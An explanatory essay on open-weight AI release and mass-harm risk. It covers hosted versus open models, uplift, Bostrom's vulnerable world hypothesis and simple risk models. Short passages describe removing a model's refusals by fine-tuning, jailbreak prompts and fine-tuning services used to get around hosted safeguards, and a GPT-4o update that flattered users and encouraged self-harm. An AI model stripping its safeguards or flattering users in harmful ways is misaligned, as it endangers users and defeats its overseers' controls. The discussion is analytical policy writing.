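# Open AI access and the spread of destructive capability

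## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Open access to artificial intelligence (AI) means, at a minimum, that anyone can use an AI model. In its fuller form, anyone can also download the model, run it on their own machines and change it. Supporters often call this the democratization of AI. Critics answer that nobody can share a general capability without also sharing its harmful uses. A model good enough to help a graduate student plan a virology experiment may also be good enough to help someone who wants to start an epidemic, and both attackers and defenders can use software that finds security holes. On this view, giving everyone such a model gives everyone some power to cause mass harm, including the few people who would use that power.

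The worry that technology will spread destructive capability is older than today's AI models. The computer scientist Bill Joy wrote in 2000 of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", and in 2019 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a more general version, the vulnerable world hypothesis. Since then, developers have begun to publish highly capable models for download, so governments and companies now have to decide how to respond.

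### Four meanings of democratization

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes at least four aims that people call "democratizing" AI. Democratizing use makes AI easier for a wide range of people to use. Democratizing development lets more people help design, build and modify it. For example, more than 1,000 volunteers spent a year building a language model named BLOOM. Democratizing profits spreads the money, through taxes or through a promise by AI companies to give away part of any enormous windfall. Democratizing governance brings democratic processes into decisions about how people build, use and share AI. The claim about mass harm concerns use and development, because sharing profits or letting people vote on the rules doesn't give anyone a dangerous tool.

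These aims can conflict. If a public votes to restrict an AI system, democratic governance reduces open use, and for this reason Seger and colleagues deny that widening access is good in itself. Their example is an AI tool for drug discovery. Few people outside pharmaceutical research would gain much from having the tool, a malicious user could use it to find new toxins, and society can share the resulting medicines without sharing the tool. This example favours restriction more than most would. Far more people benefit from direct access to a general-purpose model, so restricting one would take away much more benefit. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts weekly users of the leading systems at 700 million or more.

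### Why releasing a model differs from offering a service

A model's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users reach it over the internet through an app or a programming interface. Many people call open-weight models "open source", but Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, reserves that term for releases that also include the training data and code. The distinction matters for research but much less here, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter a model. Some forms of access fall between open-weight and hosted, such as when a provider keeps the weights but lets customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples.

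Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot get them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm. In August, it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when the paper was written. If that model had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have released a better one, but every existing copy would have kept working. Sites that distribute models can delete a listing, which Bengio and colleagues think stops many casual users but not a motivated person who finds a copy elsewhere.

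The asymmetry affects how a cautious developer should reason about mistakes. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that a developer can always release a closed model later but can never close an open one. Wrongly withholding a model deprives potential users of some months of benefit, whereas wrongly releasing one leaves the developer with no remedy of its own. Their point carries some weight because several of them work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

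The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do: monitor and rate-limit usage, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and shut the model down. None of these works on a downloaded copy. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the AI company Anthropic had found people using its hosted model Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic could find and ban those accounts partly because Claude runs on systems it oversees.

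Finally, users can remove an open model's safeguards. Developers train models to decline harmful requests, and hosts usually add filters on inputs and outputs. Someone running their own copy can leave the filters off, and further training can undo the refusals. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of text models altered in this way already exist. They expect enough additional training to defeat any model's protections, so that a developer can at best make the job expensive. That expense offers limited protection because, as Tse and colleagues observe, one competent team can do the work and republish the model, and ordinary users then only have to download it.

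Hosted models are still not secure. Users also find prompts that get around their refusals, and customers have overridden safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some hosts sell. Restricted weights can also leak. Meta limited its LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, but according to Seger and colleagues, the weights were on a public file-sharing network a week later. A hosted model may therefore be only modestly more secure than an open one on the day of release, but the gap is much larger afterwards because only the host can still respond to what it learns.

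The properties that worry critics are largely the ones that users want. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) repeats a 2024 list by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues: broader access, easier customization, the ability to adapt and run a model locally, and no way for the developer to rescind access or monitor use. A hospital that keeps patient records on its own machines benefits from the lack of monitoring because the developer cannot read its files, but this also prevents the developer from seeing what an attacker does with the model. Open-weight developers do not yet have a technical way to monitor for misuse while keeping users' data private.

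### Dual use, destructive capability, uplift and marginal risk

Knowledge or technology is dual-use when people can use it to do good or harm. Finding flaws in software is a standard example, since defenders need to find a flaw to repair it and attackers need to find one to break in.

Destructive capability means the practical ability to cause mass death or society-wide damage, as distinct from knowing facts about how someone might do so. A person who has read everything published about a virus may still fail in the laboratory for lack of materials, money or tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and that written instructions do not convey. An AI model matters to the argument to the extent that it supplies what such a person is missing. Evaluators therefore test models on troubleshooting and tacit knowledge as well as on textbook facts. In one such test from August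 2025, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, the open model gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model. The gap is small, but the test scored answers to questions, so it does not show how much either model would help a novice carry out laboratory work.

Two measures of AI's contribution, uplift and marginal risk, are often used and easily confused. Uplift is how much better people perform a harmful task with AI than with the tools they already had. Researchers measure it by comparing a group given an AI model with a group given, for example, only the internet. Marginal risk is the risk that a particular release adds beyond what existing models and other technology already allow. If a new model gives novices substantial uplift over a search engine, but an equally capable model has been available for download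 since last year, releasing the new one adds very little marginal risk.

By that reasoning, each release in a long series can seem acceptable. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk may compound. As a hypothetical example, if each of ten successive releases raised a risk by 10 per cent over the level before, the risk would end up at about 2.6 times where it started, although no single increase would look alarming. This is one reason to doubt that a release should be judged by marginal risk alone.

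### The argument in premises

With these terms the claim becomes an argument of four premises and a conclusion.

1. General AI capability includes some capability for mass harm.
2. Open access gives that capability to everyone.
3. A small fraction of people would use it to cause mass harm.
4. For some harms, defence does not keep up with attack.
5. Therefore, wide access raises the risk of mass harm.

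The argument needs only one kind of harm for which all four premises hold, so strong defences against hacking would not address a worry about engineered disease. For any given harm, though, the argument fails if even one premise is false. Tse and colleagues divide the problem in a similar way for developers deciding whether to release a model. They consider what the model can do, the conditions in which people will run it, who might misuse it and how well society can withstand the damage. They conclude that the same model could be acceptable in a well-prepared society and unacceptable in a less prepared one.

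Premise 1 is about capability, and the evidence for it comes from tests of models and from controlled trials with human participants. Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version to be as capable as it could make it in biology and hacking. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that this version still did worse than o3, a closed model that the company had rated below its "High" danger level in biology. The result was reassuring about one model in August 2025 but has little bearing on stronger ones released since. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models that same year because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Being unable to rule out such help is much weaker evidence than showing that the models provide it. Trials in which novices attempt real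 laboratory tasks are the most direct way to reduce this uncertainty.

Premise 2 is too strong as stated. The most capable models are usually hosted at first, so open access spreads the best available capability only after a delay, which researchers call the open-weight lag. Casper and colleagues cite estimates of 6 to 12 months, and measurements of this lag are the main evidence on the premise. "Everyone" is also an exaggeration. Tse and colleagues note that the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and modify, and they expect well-resourced actors to account for most misuse at the frontier. The argument still works if "everyone" becomes "many more people than any developer would have chosen", but the change affects the next premise, because the people able to run such a model may not be the people most inclined to mass murder.

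Premise 3 cannot be tested in a laboratory, so the evidence comes from the historical record of small groups that sought weapons of mass destruction, reports of AI misuse, and the judgement of forecasters. Even a tiny fraction of users who would like to cause a catastrophe can matter, because one in a million of 700 million weekly users is 700 people. But they would also need the persistence and competence to carry it out, and past cases are the best guide to how often people have all three.

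The sharpest public disagreement is over premise 4 and concerns the offence-defence balance, which is whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more when both have it. In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter arguing that open models strengthen defenders. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, replied that the opposite seemed at least as likely. He fears that capable models could help attackers weaponize a pandemic virus quickly with widely available materials, while defence would take years even with an effort like Operation Warp Speed, the American crash programme for Covid-19 vaccines. He wants testing before release to settle the question and does not ask for a ban on open weights. Both sides have money at stake, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells the chips on which people run open ones. The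 balance probably differs by field. A software company can write and distribute a repair far faster than a health system can develop a vaccine and get it to a population, so evidence that AI helps network defenders is of little use for judging its effect on pandemics.

The conclusion is that the risk is higher with wide access than with narrow access, not that a catastrophe will happen. Expert forecasts address this conclusion most directly. Official concern is a weaker guide. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (2026) reports that leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled terrorist attack as a credible possibility, but this is evidence of what they are preparing for and says very little about how likely an attack is.

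The conclusion also does not settle what anyone should do. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* rejects the idea that open models are inherently dangerous and argues that government restrictions pose the greater risk, to innovation and liberty. Someone could accept all four premises and still side with Cato if the added risk were small and the benefits of openness large. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers between open release and prohibition, which allow release where developers can show it is safe and defer it where they cannot. Whether such tiers would work is a separate empirical question, and the closest evidence comes from the rules governments already use to restrict who can obtain explosives, pathogens and dangerous drugs.

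## Knowledge-enabled mass destruction and the vulnerable world

Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in *Wired* magazine about technologies that he thought might be too dangerous to develop. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) contrasted the nuclear, biological and chemical weapons of the twentieth century with genetics, nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) and robotics. Building a nuclear weapon took raw materials that were almost impossible to get and information that governments guarded closely, while biological and chemical weapons programmes tended to need large-scale operations. Joy expected the newer technologies to need neither large facilities nor rare materials, so that knowledge alone would let individuals or small groups do enormous harm. Companies were also developing these technologies for sale, whereas governments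 had kept most weapons work inside their own laboratories.

Joy's other worry was self-replication. Unlike a bomb, an engineered virus or a self-copying machine can multiply after its release, so the damage no longer depends on how much the attacker can build. Joy called the combination "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, had killed three people in a 17-year bombing campaign and gravely injured a friend of Joy's, and Joy thought it lucky that Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist. On this view, some people already have the motive for mass destruction, and their weak tools have protected everyone else.

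The essay's discussion of genetics has held up best. Joy thought a breakthrough to molecular "assemblers", machines that could build almost any product cheaply, was quite likely by 2020, but nobody has built one. His claim that "knowledge alone" would be enough was too strong even for genetics, because laboratory work requires materials and tacit knowledge. A more defensible claim is that attackers will need less equipment and skill over time. How far those requirements have fallen is an empirical question, and Joy offered little evidence on it.

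### Relinquishment, and the reply from Brown and Duguid

Joy considered building defences but rejected the idea. Eric Drexler, whose books had made nanotechnology widely known, had proposed an immune system for the biosphere, made of tiny machines that would fight dangerous replicators. Joy answered that nothing could stop such a system from attacking the biosphere itself, much as an autoimmune disease attacks the body. He expected defences against engineered organisms and robots to arrive too late or to be as dangerous as the threat. He saw relinquishment as the only realistic alternative, which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and, where necessary, not pursuing the knowledge behind them.

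Joy's precedent was the American decision to give up biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. As Joy tells it, the United States realized that these weapons would take great effort to create but that rogue states and terrorists could then copy them easily. The precedent is weaker than he made it sound, because the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after signing it. A weapon is also easier to give up than a technology with valuable civilian uses. Joy admitted that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics don't divide cleanly into commercial and military work, so verification would have to extend into private companies on an unprecedented scale, weakening privacy and the protection of trade secrets.

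In *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) argue that Joy left out how societies respond. They say that technology and society shape each other, so nobody can predict the future from the technology alone. In 1974, nuclear experts expected about 4,000 American nuclear power plants by the end of the century, but the country ended up with about 100. Genetically modified crops looked unstoppable in the late 1990s until they met resistance from European regulators, Indian protesters and wary consumers. Brown and Duguid add that replication always depends on an environment. A virus that kills its hosts too efficiently runs out of hosts, and people can make the environment less hospitable through sanitation, disease reporting and oversight of laboratories.

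Brown and Duguid also worried that exaggerated fear of new technology could make civil liberties look expendable. They gave the example of Thomas Malthus, who by their account calculated that by 2000 the human population would be 256 times larger, with only nine times as much food. The population grew about sixfold, but his reasoning helped to justify the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century.

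Most of their examples involve companies that needed customers. A boycott can ruin a seed company, but it can't stop someone who sells nothing and plans to release a pathogen. Their point about laboratories is more relevant, because researchers who work in close networks watch one another and share what they know about countermeasures, but it applies much less to someone working alone. They also doubted that these technologies would annihilate society, but accepted that people might use them to do a good deal of lesser damage. They were no better than Joy at forecasting. They thought computer science was still almost as far as ever from a machine with the language skills of a five-year-old, but people now hold fluent conversations with AI systems.

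### The urn of inventions

Nineteen years after Joy's essay, Nick Bostrom took up a similar question about invention in general in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn, with no way to put them back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

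Bostrom's main illustration starts from the physicist Leo Szilard's idea of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Physicists later found that a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both of which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that a bomb instead needed only a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard would have tried to keep this secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. A government could ban physics research, but expelled physics students would work out the reason, and foreign scientists would make the same discovery. It could confiscate glass and batteries but could never collect all of them. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live under constant surveillance, with execution on the spot for anyone who owns the wrong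 materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody is left who can assemble a bomb.

This "easy nukes" story is fiction, but the physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a reason to take it seriously. At wholesale electricity prices, the energy in a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000, so energy is not what makes nuclear weapons expensive. Nobody could have known before doing the physics that there was no easy way to release that energy. Nielsen also argues that something so destructive could be easy without ever having happened by accident, because people who understand a field search it deliberately and can find configurations that chance would not produce in billions of years.

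Bostrom's hypothesis is conditional. If people keep developing new technology, they will sooner or later gain capabilities that make it extremely likely that civilization will be devastated. The exception is if civilization has by then moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines that condition by three features of the present world:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
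- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly when states' vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few actors, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts more than a decade. He notes that this share of the population is more than double the share killed by the two world wars and the Spanish flu combined, and that world GDP fell by an estimated 15 per cent or less in the Great Depression. He sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when staying in the present condition would be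 bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it.

Bostrom leaves open whether the Vulnerable World Hypothesis is true, and says only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. His thought experiments support about that much, since they show that a black ball is conceivable but don't estimate how likely one is. Nielsen proposes a rival, the Friendly World Hypothesis, on which humanity is extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization near-inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic condition. Both could be true, because they set different thresholds for harm. For example, a technology that was almost certain to kill a fifth of humanity, but would leave civilization standing, would make the world vulnerable in Bostrom's sense and could still leave it friendly in Nielsen's.

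### The same team with opposite verdicts

Open access is most directly relevant to what Bostrom calls a Type-1 vulnerability, a technology so destructive and so easy to use that, in the semi-anarchic condition, the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. Two of his examples show how ease of use and destructiveness trade off.

In Bostrom's "moderately easy nukes" scenario, a team of five semi-skilled people spends a year making one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes. Bostrom thinks this might not quite amount to a civilizational vulnerability because most cities would probably survive. The threat from a well-resourced group such as Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that sought nuclear and biological weapons, would still grow substantially. In "moderately easy bio-doom", the same kind of team spends a year making a biological agent that can kill billions after a single release. Bostrom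 considers this a civilizational vulnerability and expects that civilization would probably be destroyed within a few years.

The verdicts differ because devastation would take many bombs but only one success with the biological agent. Suppose, for illustration, that each small bomb kills 100,000 people. Killing 1.2 billion would take 12,000 bombs, which means 60,000 person-years of work and thousands of chances for the police to notice. The biological agent would take five person-years. The comparison exaggerates the gap, since the economy would probably collapse long before the last bomb, but the gap would still be very large. A police force that caught 99 per cent of the teams would prevent most of the bombings but could still fail to stop the pathogen.

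Bostrom's general rule is that a Type-1 vulnerability exists when it is extremely easy to cause moderate harm or moderately easy to cause extreme harm. The original "easy nukes" scenario is an example of the first kind. One person could not devastate civilization with such a bomb, but hundreds of people acting separately might each destroy a city. The rule also means that a tool's danger depends on both its uplift and the harm one success could cause. The same improvement in a novice's chances matters far more if one success could start a pandemic than if it would shut down one company's computers.

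Limiting a capability to a few governments or companies protects against the apocalyptic residual, but not against a Type-2a vulnerability, in which powerful actors can devastate civilization and have an incentive to do so. During the Cold War, missile submarines helped to keep the peace because neither superpower could destroy the other's fleet in a first attack and so escape retaliation. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes submarines easy to track, along with others that make a surprise attack more likely to succeed. Whichever side struck first would then survive relatively unscathed, and mutual fear could push both towards war, even though only two governments had the weapons. He suggests that a race to build superintelligent AI could create a real vulnerability of this type, in which the leading developer has to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing to a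 more reckless rival.

His remaining types involve no intent to destroy. In a Type-2b vulnerability, many people each have a reason to do slight damage that adds up to devastation, as would happen if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide. In a Type-0 vulnerability, a discovery carries a hidden risk and causes devastation by accident. Bostrom illustrates this risk with the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which scientists expected to yield 6 megatonnes but which yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute.

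### Four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world, and their price

A vulnerable world could still avoid destruction if civilization left the semi-anarchic condition or stopped developing technology. Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize such a world.

One option is to restrict technological development. A complete halt would require nearly all inventive activity in the world to stop, and Bostrom considers the resulting permanent stagnation itself an existential catastrophe. Selective restraint would sacrifice much less. He would discourage research on enriching uranium with lasers, for example, because slightly cheaper nuclear energy would not make up for easier access to bomb material. More broadly, he recommends "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Joy's relinquishment is also a form of restriction. The main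 weakness of this option is that it may only delay a dangerous discovery, because other people can make it later.

Another option is to change people's motives so that fewer belong to the "apocalyptic residual", those who want to destroy civilization. Bostrom estimates that halving the residual would cut the risk from Type-1 vulnerabilities by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows how many attackers a future technology would require and he treats each tenfold step (one attacker, ten, a hundred and so on) as roughly equally likely. Suppose the residual is one person in a million, or about 8,000 people. Halving it to 4,000 helps only if devastation requires between 4,000 and 8,000 attackers. On a logarithmic scale, that is log 2 ÷ log 8,000, or about 8 per cent, of the range from one attacker to 8,000. Reducing the residual to zero would mean re-engineering human nature worldwide. Screening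 staff can help for a few years if only certain laboratories can use a new technology.

Bostrom thinks that a general solution to Type-1 vulnerabilities would require extremely effective preventive policing. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a deliberately Orwellian-named "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. AI software classifies what the wearer is doing, and officers review anything suspicious. If the system cost about $140 per person per year, the total would be less than 1 per cent of world GDP. But it could help despots suppress rebellion and majorities punish unpopular ways of living, and merely having it ready would create a risk of what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". Waiting until a threat appears is also risky, because a dangerous method could spread within hours or days, while the system would take many years to build.

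The last option is global governance strong enough to make states cooperate when they have powerful reasons not to. It is needed for Type-2a vulnerabilities because a state's control over its own citizens does not restrain the state itself. It would also matter for a pathogen that could kill billions, since one country that refused to police its citizens would endanger all the others. But it would create a single point of failure, because if a bad ideology took hold in a world government, people might never see a better alternative.

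Bostrom takes no position on whether the benefits of surveillance and global governance would outweigh their drawbacks. He does suggest starting with partial measures, such as background checks in some laboratories, better monitoring of disease outbreaks and limits on who can make DNA to order.

### Criticisms and replies

Surveillance has drawn the most attention. After Bostrom gave a TED talk on the paper, the news site Futurism reported him as arguing that mass government surveillance will be necessary to stop technology from destroying humanity. A commenter on *enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to such readings, saying that Bostrom calls surveillance necessary only given a biological black ball that could kill billions after one malicious use. The claim is conditional, but the commenter makes the condition too narrow.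 In his own summary, Bostrom extends it to any general ability to cope with inventions that put mass destruction in individuals' hands. He also writes that the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. The paper therefore gives readers who find the hypothesis likely a strong but not conclusive reason to support surveillance.

Surveillance might also create more of the people it is meant to stop if it drifts towards totalitarianism. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes a significant fraction of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence, and he would need data on actual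 attackers to show how large the effect is.

Bostrom responds to the totalitarian risk by arguing that a carefully designed system built in calm times might pre-empt a worse one built in a panic. Its designers could also require several independent parties to agree before anyone used it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests a related safeguard, in which AI systems do the monitoring and operators then wipe the systems' memories. These ideas might reduce the political harm, but nobody has shown that they would work across a whole country, let alone against a government determined to evade them.

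Ćirković also criticizes Bostrom for treating invention as a series of random draws. He wants researchers to map possible technologies, find the black balls in advance and leave them in the urn. A good car mechanic can similarly find a fault by knowing how the parts fit together, without memorizing tens of thousands of them. Ćirković answers the objection that the task is too complex by arguing that experts have often wrongly declared things impossible, so sceptics bear the burden of proof. That reply is weak, since past errors about other problems don't show that this one is solvable.

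Bostrom had already modified his urn metaphor by suggesting balls whose texture hints at their colour, or balls joined by elastic bands so that drawing one pulls out others. Ćirković accepts that Bostrom's call for more risk assessment could cover his own proposal. The more serious problem is that a map of catastrophic technologies would help anyone looking for such a technology. Bostrom warns that risk assessment can itself produce hazardous information, and Nielsen gives an example. The weapons designer Ted Taylor told a journalist that there was a very simple way to make a crude nuclear bomb but refused to describe it in full. A physicist who read the interview then worked out a design. Building the bomb still required plutonium, which is controlled, but a technology that needed only common materials would have no such barrier.

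Nielsen also questions whether a ball's colour is fixed. Whether a pathogen can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well people's immune systems can fight it, so the danger depends on the state of the world as well as the laws of nature. Nielsen's point is compatible with Bostrom's account, in which a vulnerability can close once people can afford adequate protection, but it gives more weight to defence, because a new vaccine could turn a black ball grey.

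For people who want to keep access wide, defensive technology is the most attractive alternative to surveillance. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has argued for accelerating it under the name "d/acc", and Nielsen notes that this overlaps heavily with Bostrom's differential technological development. Bostrom does consider defence, but he argues that it cannot be the whole answer where protection is much harder to develop than the weapon, or where attackers keep the advantage even once both technologies are mature. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that defence has to work against every weapon of mass destruction, since deterrence would not apply. Excellent vaccines would not be enough if attackers could cause mass death in some other way that nobody could block.

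Nielsen is concerned with who would pay for protection. Everyone benefits from protection against a pandemic whether or not they helped fund it, so markets supply too little. He suggests new financial instruments or taxes on harmful side effects, possibly including an "AI danger tax" that would also cover harms from the open-source models a company releases. He recognizes that future harms are harder to price than past ones, so such a tax would be hard to set for the catastrophes that Joy and Bostrom describe, which are all in the future.

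## How access, motive and defence combine in theory

Bostrom's thought experiments show that ease of use and the harm from one success both matter, but they don't say how much risk wider access would add. A very simple model gives a first answer:

*expected successful attacks a year = people able to attack × chance that each tries in a year × chance that an attempt succeeds*

Multiplying the result by the average number of deaths per success gives expected deaths a year. The table uses hypothetical numbers and assumes that each able person has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in any year, independently of everyone else.

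| People able | Average attempts a year | Chance of at least one attempt | Chance of a success, if 1 in 100 attempts works | Chance of a success, if 1 in 10 works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% | 1% | 9.5% |

The damage done by each successful attack makes more difference than anything in the table. With a million able people and a 1 per cent success rate, one attack succeeds per century on average. If a successful attack kills 10 people, the average is one death per decade. If it kills 10 million, the average is 100,000 deaths a year, even though almost every year has none.

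AI could raise any of these terms. Help with laboratory work might increase the number of able people or the success rate, depending on how much skill counts as "able". Counting it as both would exaggerate the risk. Doubling the success rate only doubles the expected number of successful attacks. A thousandfold increase is plausible only if AI makes many more people able to attack, so the argument about open access depends mainly on who those people would be.

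### Whether skilled people are less likely to want mass murder

The table treats skilled and unskilled people as equally likely to try. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) argues that ability and motive have rarely gone together. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career, a disciplined personality and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lacks the skill. Amodei fears that AI will break this pattern by guiding the loner through weeks or months of work, much as technical support helps a customer fix a computer.

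If he is right, the table understates the danger of wider access. Suppose the 1,000 experts are ten times less inclined to attack than everyone else. Giving their ability to a million ordinary people would then multiply expected attempts by 10,000 instead of 1,000.

Data on terrorists' education seem to point the other way. The social scientists Gambetta and Hertog found that 78 of the 178 Islamist radicals whose degree subject they knew (44 per cent) had studied engineering. Times Higher Education's *Engineers more likely to be violent extremists, book claims* reports that in their later work, 45 per cent of 71 Western-based cases had enrolled on an engineering degree at some point, against 16.2 per cent of the general Western population. If people able to make a pathogen were over-represented by the same factor of about 2.8, wider access would multiply expected attempts by about 360 instead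 of 1,000.

That adjustment is very rough, since engineers are not virologists and the sample may be skewed. Gambetta and Hertog warn that it is less likely to include lower-level members. Security Management's *Engineering Jihad?* (2009) reports the terrorism researcher Marc Sageman's objection that the data covered only groups relevant to the West and left out Algerian and Moroccan groups in which engineers were not over-represented. Sageman also thought that people arrested after 2003 differed from earlier ones. Hertog replied that they differed in level of education but not in type. Hertog doesn't think technical skill explains the pattern. According to Times Higher Education, he pointed to advice in an al-Qaeda manual to recruit people who are intelligent and inquisitive but also disciplined and obedient.

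Amodei attributes the apparent conflict to selection. If an attack requires high ability, the people who succeed will be able even if ability and motive are negatively correlated. This explanation works well for a list of successful attackers but less well for a sample of group members, because nobody needs an engineering degree to join. Still, wider access raises the expected number of attempts as long as some of the newly able people want to attack, and the sign of the correlation affects only the size of that increase.

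The number of people who would want to carry out a destructive attack is much harder to estimate than the number who could. Amodei thinks the best objection to his own view is that bad actors may not use a capability even when they have it. A biological attack could infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people and doesn't fit the military-style fantasies of many violent individuals. It might also take months of patience, which most of them lack. If each able person had a one-in-a-billion chance of trying in a given year, a million such people would make an average of one attempt every thousand years. Amodei replies that motives can change, that ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers put a lot of time and effort into their attacks, and that even a very rare motive has to appear only once. He would bet against an attack happening as soon as one becomes widely possible,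 but he sees a serious risk across millions of people over a few years.

The model's other independence assumption, that one person's attempt doesn't affect another's, is probably false. Amodei notes that murderers copy one another. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, and mass shootings became more common in the following two decades, although no new technology caused the change. Copying would bunch attacks together. Suppose that attempts still average one a year, but nine years in ten have none and the tenth has ten. The chance of an attempt in a given year would then fall from 63 to 10 per cent, but health services would face ten attacks in the bad year. Imitation could also raise the average, if one well-publicized attack gave other people the idea.

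### When one success is enough

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, models the extreme case in which a single success ends civilization. Sotos, a physician, wanted to explain why astronomers find no sign of other civilizations. His model has two parameters. *E* is the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilization, and *P* is the chance that each of them triggers it in a given year. The chance that civilization survives *y* years is (1 − *P*)^(*Ey*), and the median survival time is about 0.7 ÷ (*E* × *P*) years.

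For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts *E* at about 2, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia. A median survival time of 1,000 years then requires each leader's yearly chance of starting a civilization-ending war to stay below 0.035 per cent. Biotechnology could make *E* far larger. To estimate the pool of skilled people, Sotos searched the medical database PubMed for articles on genetic techniques published from 2008 to 2015. He found about 1.56 million author names, nearly 180,000 of them on five or more articles. If all 180,000 people could end civilization and each had a one-in-ten-million yearly chance of doing so, the median survival time would be about 39 years.

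That is not a forecast. Sotos says that the number of people engineering artificial organisms is certainly far smaller than the number of authors, and that no known technique would let any of them end civilization. His model also assumes that the weapon never fails. His calculation of how reliable people would have to be is more useful. He imagines hospitals that employ a million people to write custom viruses for cancer patients. If each could end civilization, each person's yearly chance of doing so would have to be below one in a billion to keep the total risk to 1 per cent over ten years. He thinks that may be impossible given human nature.

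Sotos calls his survival times a best case for any given average *P*, because they would be shorter if *P* varied. That is correct if *P* varies because some people are more dangerous than others, but wrong if it varies only because the true risk is unknown. A known yearly risk of 1 per cent leaves a 37 per cent chance of surviving a century. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1 or 1.9 per cent, the average is the same but the chance of surviving rises to about 53 per cent. Since nobody knows *P* to within a factor of ten, his figures probably overstate how confident anyone should be of an early end.

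### Whether defence catches up

Sotos includes defence only as something that reduces *E*. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) model it directly and ask what happens when attackers and defenders both become more capable. In one of their models, better tools help attackers at first and defenders later. A piece of software has a fixed number of flaws, both sides search at random, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. If there are 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 usable ones on average. If each side finds 50, the attacker has 25, but if each finds 90 the number falls back to 9, and if both find all 100 it is zero.

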